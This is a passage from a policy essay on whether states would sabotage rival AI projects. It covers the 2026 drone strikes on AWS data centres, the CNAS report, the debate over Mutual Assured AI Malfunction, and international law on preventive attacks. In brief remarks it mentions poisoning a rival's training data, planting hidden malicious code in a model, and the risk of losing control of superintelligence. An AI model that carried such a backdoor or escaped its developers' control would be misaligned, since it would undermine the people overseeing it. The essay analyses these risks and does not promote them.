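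Sabotage is attractive because the target may not know who did it, or even that anyone did. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as the rounding error that reportedly slowed GPT-4. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the CNAS report considers sabotage through physical infiltration or cyberattack and suggests that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That is plausible for one attack that does limited harm, but less so for a long campaign, since the target would eventually look for a culprit. A nervous government might also blame a rival for a run that had failed on its own.

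Mueller explains why secrecy makes defence harder. A state can try to prevent attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, by threatening punishment or by offering the attacker something better. Threats of punishment are much less effective if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. A developer would then have to rely more on protecting its systems, for example by cutting them off from the internet and watching its employees more closely. These measures would slow its research a little and make it harder for outsiders to see what it was doing.

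### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence about strikes on data centres comes from the war with Iran. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). Kahn (2026) reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

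AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres meant to keep working if another zone fails. The strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline at once. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), they damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to put out fires did more damage. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, and the whole region went offline.

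On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the region failed. AWS promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

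These attacks were retaliatory rather than preventive. A war had already begun, and Iran was hitting Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that the Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes and said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the American military. They objected to what the company was already doing, and the buildings were running ordinary services for banks and businesses. It isn't clear that the strikes hurt the American armed forces. TechRadar writes that they knocked military capabilities offline, but the military disclosed no effect on its operations in the weeks after the attack.

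The strikes affected an unfinished AI project, though that was probably not their purpose. The Emirates are considering changes to the Stargate campus, which was planned as a single five-gigawatt site covering ten square miles. They may spread the buildings around the country, put some underground, use blast-resistant concrete and add interceptors against drones and missiles. These changes would cost money and probably take time, so an attack on existing data centres can delay planned ones.

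The war has also made the location of data centers a strategic choice. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which equipment and kinds of work can safely go to which countries. A model in training is more valuable than most of what AWS lost in the Gulf, but easier to protect, since its developer can keep a copy on another continent. The chips and the power supply are much harder to duplicate.

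*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that, whoever wins the race, the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The RAND version of Burdette and Demelash likewise recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres, because a rival is less tempted to launch an attack that would achieve little.

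### What a strike on a large campus would gain

Gulf data centres were easier to strike than a campus in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be, and even a successful strike on one of those campuses might not gain much. Abilene, in Texas, has 824 megawatts, about 5% of the power at the sites Epoch AI tracks. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 3% of the computing capacity that ChinaTalk estimated for China. These shares understate the importance of such sites, because a large training run needs many closely connected chips and few places have them. The first building at Abilene took 16 months, so a developer with no other suitable site might lose a year or more. A developer with a second campus could move the training there, at the expense of slower service for its customers.

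An attacker could try to hit every large site, along with the chip factories and power stations, but that would be a major war. The attacker could not plausibly deny firing the missiles, and if the rival had nuclear weapons, the attacker would risk its own cities to delay a project that might have failed anyway. The builder could start again, so the attacker might have to repeat the strikes every year or two.

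### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, made this possibility a subject of public dispute. Stokes, a former White House official, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. He uses what he calls informed speculation to work out how the United States and China would compete. The report covers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe AGI's arrival. A government planning to intervene just before China succeeded might then be unable to tell when to act.

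The CNAS report ends with nine recommendations, which do not include bombing. One is an exercise to work out when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Others are to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, and to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and allies.

TechRadar's headline nonetheless presented bombing Chinese data centres as the author's advice. The headline had some basis, because the report does discuss strikes, but the passage TechRadar quotes calls them the option that "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That goes further than an exercise but is far from recommending an attack.

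An exercise commits a government to very little. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series run by RAND, in which participants face an invented AI crisis and discuss its implications at a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. Playing through a strike on China might well persuade officials that it was a bad idea, but it might also leave them with a list of targets and a better understanding of how to hit them.

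Chinese commentators paid more attention to the strikes than to the exercise. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed CNAS's links with the American government and suggested that the ideas could become official policy when CNAS staff moved into public office. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if countries could label any supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat, and called for more cooperation on AI. The news site Guancha used "utterly reckless" in its headline and objected to treating a technology that doesn't yet exist as grounds for attacking civilian sites.

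These are press commentaries rather than official statements, and Chinese newspapers have reasons to present an American think tank's idea as the Pentagon's. But a military planner in Beijing can't be sure that the Pentagon won't adopt it. The cheapest precautions would be the ones the Emirates are now considering, which are to disperse data centres and move some underground. If China did the same, American analysts would find its next project harder to judge.

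## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter or provoke

The United States and China could each sabotage the other's AI projects, and both governments presumably know it. This knowledge could provoke attacks, or it could restrain both sides if each expected any attempt at dominance to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it would restrain them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, which meant that neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

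### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the premise that rivals have reason to fear a state's superintelligence project whether or not the state keeps control of it. A state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, an advantage Hendrycks and colleagues compare to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger.

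The second premise is that rivals can see such a project coming, because it needs enormous data centres and because AI companies guard their secrets poorly. The third is that rivals can disrupt it fairly easily. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state seeking dominance must expect others to wreck its project before it is finished, so no state will dare to try.

A worried state would escalate in steps, beginning with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the builder a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. All of this is preventive action, although MAIM's supporters often call it preemption.

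Hendrycks and colleagues expect mutual deterrence through the threat of sabotage to arise by itself, but they think governments will have to work to keep it stable. They recommend that states tell each other what they would attack and how they would escalate. States should also watch rival projects, prepare ways to disable them, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that merely serves customers. They should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could later supplement spying.

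Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several critics and add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while each side's projects stay vulnerable to sabotage.

### Whether a rival's lead would look fatal

Wildeford and Delaney question the first premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that American models have been only months ahead of Chinese ones, that China could probably steal a leading model, and that nuclear weapons would still deter a state that had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead in time could become a huge lead in capability once AI systems do all AI research. They call this stage an intelligence recursion and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI helps people.

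In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr says he thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps rather than in one leap, and will reach some fields long before others. He expects that new scientific ideas will still need testing and factories will still need time to make new products. He also cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

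The acceleration of 2026 makes Mazarr's slow timetable less plausible, but it hasn't produced the decisive lead that the first premise requires. Deterrence depends on whether leaders expect such a lead. In a later review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He thinks Chinese spies would follow American progress well, but notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

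### Missed projects and false alarms

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see each other's projects well enough for deterrence to work. His *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes two possible mistakes. American officials might order sabotage after seeing China stockpile chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design and let China win.

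Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres, when better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from two American administrations. Spying could fill some of the gaps, but an agent who can tell how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough can often steal the breakthrough too. A builder afraid of sabotage would also have good reason to spread false reports that it was behind.

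In Arnold's worst case, each government expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. Powell found this same mechanism behind preemptive war, and it doesn't require either side to be close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even if it had never heard of MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder could make its first response milder. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare the weapons and decide in advance when to use them. A false alarm is probably more dangerous in a country with a ready plan and a team trained to carry it out.

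The risk of sabotage by mistake accumulates over time, even if such mistakes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two governments has a 2% chance per year of sabotaging a harmless project because of a false alarm. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one over ten years is about 33%. If the yearly chance is 0.5% instead, the ten-year chance is still about 10%. Most of these mistakes might be small cyberattacks, but any of them could start an escalation between the two countries.

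### Where to draw the line

Even a government with good intelligence about its rivals would have to decide what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion as one red line. Hendrycks expects the recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests this idea against seven conditions for deterrence:

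1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain the line clearly.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It has the will to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs the possible gain.
7. The other side's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis finds the most trouble in the first three. A recursion is about the last moment at which a rival could act, and it might move too fast for anyone to respond. A builder could also hand research over to AI gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, is also difficult because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

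The events of 2026 mostly support him. AI sped up Anthropic's research gradually, and even METR, with access to internal data, could give only a wide range for the effect. A foreign intelligence service would have found it very hard to tell in which month Anthropic crossed a threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly which flights into NATO airspace would lead an ally to shoot down a jet, but the uncertainty still deters it.

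These examples involve events that everyone can see. Americans would notice a blackout, even if nobody had said beforehand how large it would have to be to bring retaliation. But outsiders might not know whether an intelligence recursion had happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that an attacker could use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it had gone too far. The warning works only if the rival knows who attacked and why. The first step on the escalation ladder is covert, so an attacker that wants to send a warning has to give up some deniability and risk retaliation.

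Abecassis says the plan for inspections is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Ordinary spying might provide enough information at first. If it didn't, the state would have to threaten something else, such as unrelated AI projects or assets outside AI, and the other side would see that as blackmail.

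He prefers an earlier line, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in very large data centres. Rivals could monitor these activities much more easily. But most large data centres are commercial, and such a rule could have made OpenAI's Abilene campus a target in 2024, more than a year before its first building was running. States would also have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines once inspections exist, though they don't share his aim of stopping advanced development altogether.

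### Whether sabotage would stop a determined builder

Hendrycks and Khoja have some good reasons to think AI projects are vulnerable. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to move underground easily, the chip supply chain is fragile, and a company that fixed its weak security would lose time to competitors. But damaging a project is much easier than stopping it.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller doubt that either country could stop the other's AI project without using nuclear weapons, because the attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. Stopping a large training run may require hitting fewer, since few sites can host one. But stopping a recursion might be harder, because copies of a finished model can do research wherever there are enough chips.

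In the war games that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but never stopped it. He warns that he has seen only a limited number of games, and that people playing a game may not behave like governments. Still, the result suggests that MAIM could lead to a long campaign of sabotage instead of restraint. For Hendrycks, who worries about losing control of superintelligence, even a slower race could be a partial success.

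Sabotage could also work by creating doubt. Delaney points out that China might plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with military tasks, even if nobody could find anything wrong with it.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how effective sabotage has to be to deter a builder by itself. Let the present situation be worth 0, successful dominance 100, and a bid that sabotage stops −10, for the wasted money. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, a state that weighs only average results will try when

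100(1 − s) − 10s > 0

It will therefore hold back only if s is above about 91%. If the attacker also threatens wider punishment, so that a failed bid is worth −100, the threshold drops to 50%. That is why Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from sabotage of AI projects towards threats against other targets, which are more likely to start a war.

Fear of the rival makes deterrence harder. If the builder thinks holding back would let its rival win, it may value holding back at −50 instead of 0. Sabotage alone then can't deter it, even if it is certain to work, because losing 10 is better than losing 50. With the wider punishment, s has to exceed 75% to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make the related objection that a state that gives up its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme an enemy destroys, so it might as well try.

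Leaders who dislike risk might hold back at lower odds than these. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a determined builder, because the builder would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. A rival could push the builder towards safer methods by threatening the most dangerous ones most heavily. But the rival would have to tell the methods apart from outside, which brings back the problem of observation.

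### Retaliation and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, it is visible, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will probably survive and reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks clear lines, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they consider the other three features doubtful.

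Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison irrelevant. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project because the project threatens it, rather than waiting to retaliate after an attack. The builder may be afraid to continue even if it could never identify the saboteur. This answers the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike well, but it doesn't solve the problems of visibility and effectiveness.

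Sabotage also leaves the victim free to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, which would greatly weaken its threat to sabotage American AI. A commenter on their article who defends MAIM calls such threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and accepts that they could plausibly undermine MAIM.

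A state that is behind in AI may be harder to deter from sabotage than one that is ahead, because it would lose less if an exchange of attacks ended both states' AI projects. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, compares such an exchange to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. He therefore thinks a threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI projects would often be too weak.

Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become a nuclear war because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM keeps both sides permanently ready to do so. With Rehman and Mueller, he warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Each state would also be under pressure to attack before its rival reached superintelligence, because after that the rival might be able to block the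 attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw a different comparison, to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. When they wrote in September 2025, the June strikes looked like a limited success. By the end of 2026 there had been a second war, and inspectors still could not find Iran's most enriched uranium. The comparison supports their claim that states will use force against a project they fear, but is poor evidence that using force leads to a stable peace.

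### Whether China would act and America would yield

Delaney's review divides MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each. China has to expect a disastrous loss of power (70%). It then has to take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%). The United States then has to back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

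The same figures give a 42% chance that the first two steps happen, and so about a 17% chance, which he doesn't calculate, that China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down. War is most likely in that case, though not inevitable. His numbers are personal judgements, and raising each by ten points gives a 39% chance of MAIM, while lowering each by ten gives 15%.

China has practical reasons to hesitate before sabotaging American AI projects. Its longest-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and Delaney says it apparently has no way to launch a conventional strike on the American mainland that Washington would recognise as conventional. A missile aimed at a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear war. Cyberattacks are easier to imagine, because states already carry them out against each other. China could also decide to copy American progress and put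 it to use faster. Mueller thinks sabotage might then seem counterproductive and spying much more valuable.

Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so American leaders might also mistake a real threat for a bluff. He still thinks a democratic government would probably prefer a negotiated slowdown to a nuclear crisis, especially if China agreed to slow its own projects. But giving in to threats could make the government look weak at home. Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it has little chance of competing in AI by other means.

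### How a threatened builder would respond

A government that believed a rival might sabotage its AI project could continue the project and make it harder to hit, harder to find or quicker to finish. Several of these responses would reduce the advance warning that MAIM depends on.

| Builder's response | Effect on sabotage | Effect on outside warning |
|---|---|---|
| Burying or shielding sites | Harder once the work is complete | Small, since construction is visible |
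| Tightening computer security | Harder | Worse, because spies learn less |
| Concealing or misreporting progress | Harder to aim and time | Much worse |
| Spreading work over more sites | Harder | Slightly worse with large campuses, much worse with small ones |
| Speeding up | Less time to carry it out | Similar signals, less time to interpret them |
| Relying more on post-training and better algorithms | Fewer new sites to attack | Much worse |
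| Threatening retaliation | As easy, but riskier | None |

Shielding a data centre from missiles does little to hide it. A rival that saw the digging would know that an attack would soon become harder, and might strike before the work was finished, as Israel struck Osirak before its reactor started. The commenter who defends MAIM suggests that a state could threaten to attack any attempt to build a large underground data centre.

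Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that a rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would have confirmed its hostile intentions. That inference is unreliable, because a cautious builder could harden its projects in the same way as one seeking dominance. The Emirates are considering underground buildings because of Iranian drones, not superintelligence, and Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience as a way to prevent conflict.

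Computer security has the same ambiguity. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that under MAIM, security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting the models but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the work. No one has shown how a company could maintain that level of security. Protection against criminals often works against foreign spies too, and a company that left a way in for one government might let in others.

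Complete protection would be expensive. Mueller observes that an attacker can choose the weakest point, so protecting most of a project may achieve little, and private companies will resist measures that slow them down. Even good defences may not deter cheap cyberattacks, since a state can keep trying them even if each has a small chance of success. Mueller also mentions putting likely targets near civilians, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, which would make an attack look more likely to lead to escalation.

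Hurrying is perhaps the most dangerous response to a threat of sabotage. If a builder expected sabotage within a year, it might cut short its safety tests to finish in nine months. The threat would then increase the risk of losing control of the system, even though that risk was one of the reasons for making the threat. A rival would see roughly the same construction but have less time to work out what it meant.

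A threatened developer could most easily make its progress harder for outsiders to detect by getting more from its existing sites. Pretraining on a new campus gives outsiders something to watch and attack, while the kind of post-training that produced o1 and R1 gives them much less. Companies already have commercial reasons to work this way, and a threat aimed at large training runs would add another reason. The rival making the threat might then see construction slow and think that deterrence was working, while the models kept improving.

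Better methods still need chips, however, and a developer that abandoned large campuses would have fewer computers for experiments and for running its models. Sabotage threats might therefore limit the size of a country's AI industry more than the capability of its best model.

### A forecast or a recommendation

MAIM's supporters make one claim about what frightened states will do and another about what those states should do, and the two are easy to confuse. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that they expected MAIM to become "the default regime", but also wrote about what the United States had to do for it to work.

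China's doubts about superintelligence, its fear of American retaliation and the limits of sabotage all weaken the forecast. So does the apparent lack of threats or sabotage so far. Abecassis asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's projects, beyond using export controls, and the question still applied in December 2026. This is only moderate evidence, because governments hide successful sabotage and no one had yet announced a fully automated AI research programme.

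False alarms, hair-trigger plans and the incentive to hide mainly count against the recommendation. MAIM could still happen despite them, because states sometimes do dangerous things. Poor visibility and vague red lines count against both the recommendation and the forecast, though not equally. States might still attack on bad information, which would fulfil the forecast of sabotage but not of a stable balance.

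The reply that every race to superintelligence would be dangerous supports the forecast that states will threaten sabotage more than it supports the recommendation that they prepare for it. Agreed escalation ladders and better communication would probably reduce the danger if states were going to threaten sabotage anyway, but teaching them to prepare for it could create a new danger if they were not.

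In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see some promise in carefully designed deterrence, alongside cooperation, as an alternative to racing. They illustrate the usual argument for racing with a game in which each country gets 3 if both hold back, while a country that races alone gets 4. A threat of sabotage would remove the temptation to race alone if it lowered that payoff below 3, but the payoffs only rank the outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how large the threat would have to be.

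Barnett and Scher compare a world of mutual sabotage threats with one much like today's, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone. They judge that the world with sabotage threats has a lower risk of losing control of AI but a higher risk of war. Someone could reasonably accept more risk of war to slow the development of superintelligence if they think it is nearly impossible to control, but not if they think the technical problem is manageable.

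Delaney shows how much the practical advice depends on which strategy a government chooses. A government that wanted MAIM would build its data centres in remote places and stop short of the tightest security, so that rivals could see and reach its projects. A government that preferred to race would harden its data centres, spread out its training and threaten severe retaliation. A government that did half of each, by preparing to sabotage others while hardening its own projects, would give its rivals a reason to attack early, because they would see their own projects in growing danger and their chance to respond in kind running out.

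## Whether an unfinished project can justify an attack

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project will want to call it self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that critics who call the threat of sabotage coercive are mistaking self-defence for aggression. Few international lawyers would accept a claim of self-defence against an unfinished project. Whether such an attack could be morally justified is more open, particularly if the danger is that the builder will lose control of its AI.

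### The Charter and the Caroline

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, states must not threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises under Article 42, and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

The UN Security Council could in principle authorise action against a half-built data centre, because it can respond to any "threat to the peace", not just an attack. But the United States and China can each veto that, so the Council won't authorise a strike on the data centres at Abilene or Horinger. An attacker would have to justify a strike as self-defence.

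Read literally, Article 51 of the UN Charter applies only once an attack has begun. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, reads it this way and considers every pre-emptive strike unlawful unless the Security Council has approved it. Most lawyers think a state may use force shortly before an attack, and they usually trace that right to an incident on the Canadian border.

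In December 1837 British-Canadian forces crossed into New York and set fire to the Caroline, a private American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. They sent it over Niagara Falls, and at least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show "a necessity of self-defense, instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate. It also had to show that its forces had done nothing excessive. The British envoy accepted these principles but thought the raid had met them.

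In *Docking the Caroline*, Green points out that Webster's test was stricter than the practice of his time. Britain had defended its 1807 bombardment of Copenhagen as necessary for its own preservation, but the attack would have failed the test. Green concludes that the test is not itself binding law today but helps in understanding the modern requirements of necessity, proportionality and imminence.

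A data centre under construction doesn't come close to meeting Webster's test. The United States had twenty months to deliberate while the first building at Horinger went up, and it could use other means, such as export controls or negotiation. Webster also put the burden of proof on the attacker, which would probably have to reveal secret intelligence to meet it.

### Looser readings of imminence

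After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush's government argued that the old test no longer fitted the danger. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, notes that lawyers had usually looked for visible preparations, such as an army mobilising, but that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might give no such sign. It argues that the case for acting early is stronger when the threat is greater, and that the United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack" (quoted in PBS, 2002).

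A leader who believed that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage could easily use this reasoning and let the size of the threat make up for weak evidence. But the strategy assumes that the enemy intends to attack and that only the time and place are uncertain. When a rival is still building a data centre, nobody knows whether it will attack at all.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, has proposed a narrower alternative, the "last window of opportunity" test. He applies it in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), published on Articles of War, a blog of the US military academy at West Point. The test allows a state to strike before an attack is close in time if three conditions hold: the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attacking, it has the capability, and waiting would remove the defender's last chance to protect itself effectively.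 The attack must be "almost certainly" coming. If any of the three conditions is missing, the strike is preventive, and therefore unlawful unless the UN Security Council has approved it.

Other lawyers weigh several factors together. Nicholas Tsagourias, in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), quotes principles from the British think tank Chatham House, which include the gravity of the threatened attack, whether the enemy has a weapon or only some of its parts, and the risk of misjudging the danger. He reports that Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted a broad reading of this kind.

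An AI project might well meet Schmitt's third condition, a closing window for defense, because the developer can copy a finished model elsewhere. But that doesn't strengthen the case for a preemptive strike if the rival hasn't decided to attack. The half-built campus is at most part of something that may never be a weapon. In *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States.

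### Osirak and Iran as precedents

Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence after bombing Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council condemned it in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. The General Assembly later called the raid an act of aggression in *Resolution 36/27* and noted that Israel had refused to comply with the Council's resolution.

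The Council also recognised every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It would be hard to deny states the same right to build data centres, which no treaty forbids and which have a much weaker link to any weapon. Iraq's reactor was under international inspection, as the Council stressed, while nobody inspects AI projects. An attacker could point to this difference, but it matters little legally, because Article 2(4) protects sites whether or not anyone inspects them.

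The strikes on Iran in June 2025 were much easier to justify than an attack on a data centre would be. Iran had uranium close to weapons grade, and its leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction. Tsagourias judged the strikes lawful, partly because a state that waits for a nuclear attack may be unable to defend itself afterwards. Schmitt thought a lawyer could plausibly argue either side, but that the argument for Israel depended on reading each of his conditions generously.

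Terry Gill, a professor of military law, was more critical of the strikes on Iran. He concluded in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that they had more in common with preventive war than with self-defence, and that states have not accepted any right to use force against the spread of weapons. Just Security's *Indefensible* (2025) points out that Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and Iran has none, so an Iranian nuclear attack would have been suicidal. International lawyers who signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog also called the strikes illegal.

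Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany agree that states have no right of preventive self-defence. Their Just Security article *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) instead defends the strikes on the ground that Israel and Iran were already at war, directly and through the armed groups that Iran supports. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) sets out a similar case that the American government made for its second attack, in February 2026. The lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that no attack by Iran was imminent then, "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence".

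This defence would not apply to a strike on an AI project in peacetime, and the United States and China are not at war. The Iranian case could still matter by making governments more tolerant of early attacks. DW reports that many lawyers worry about other states' implicit support for Israel's broad view of self-defence. Gill counters that silence and expressions of "understanding" don't make new law. He accepts that some unlawful uses of force go largely uncondemned, such as the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and perhaps Israel's strike on Syria's reactor. In those cases, he argues, negotiation had almost no chance and the attacker used only the force the emergency required. An attacker would struggle to argue that negotiation over AI had almost no chance while Washington and Beijing were still setting up a channel for talks.

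### When sabotage counts as force

Cyber sabotage is the most likely kind of attack on an AI project, but it isn't always legally a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide by a group of legal experts, compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of physical attacks. Malware that wrecked a campus's cooling system and destroyed thousands of chips would probably count as force. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, which broke Iranian centrifuges, a use of force, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so. They also think poisoning a rival's training data, so that its model learns the wrong things, would usually fall below the threshold. In that case, the saboteur wouldn't need to plead self-defence.

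Sabotage short of force can still be unlawful if it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think whether sabotage is coercive depends on the saboteur's intent. Secretly making a Chinese model worse might not be coercion, but doing so to dictate China's AI policy might be. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM, because sabotage meant as a warning aims to change what the rival's government decides, which makes it harder to defend legally than sabotage the victim never notices.

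### When a data centre is a civilian object

Bombing a data centre would normally start an armed conflict if one did not already exist, and the laws of war would then limit what the attacker could hit. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying it must also bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Anything that fails either test is a civilian object. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but uses much the same definition.

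A data centre that runs an army's targeting software is a military objective, while one that serves only banks and shops is civilian. An attacker may be able to target a data centre that does both, but has to weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians, which could include the failure of a hospital's computers.

An unfinished campus has no use yet, so the attacker would have to show that its intended purpose is military. A building contract from a defence ministry would be good evidence, but AI's general usefulness to armies would not, since steel and electricity are useful to them too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, observe that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, which makes such evidence hard to find from outside.

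Researchers are civilians too, unless they belong to the armed forces. Tsagourias argues that Israel could lawfully target some of Iran's nuclear scientists, because they had expertise that Iran couldn't easily replace and were working on a weapon for a particular conflict. Under the Red Cross's guidance, scientists participate only indirectly in war, which would protect them from attack. Even on Tsagourias's view, an engineer training a commercial model would not be a lawful target.

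### Walzer and Luban on early attacks

An illegal attack can still be morally right. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer would allow a state to strike first when an enemy has shown a clear intent to injure it and is preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer thinks Israel met this standard in 1967. He rejects wars fought merely because a neighbour is growing stronger.

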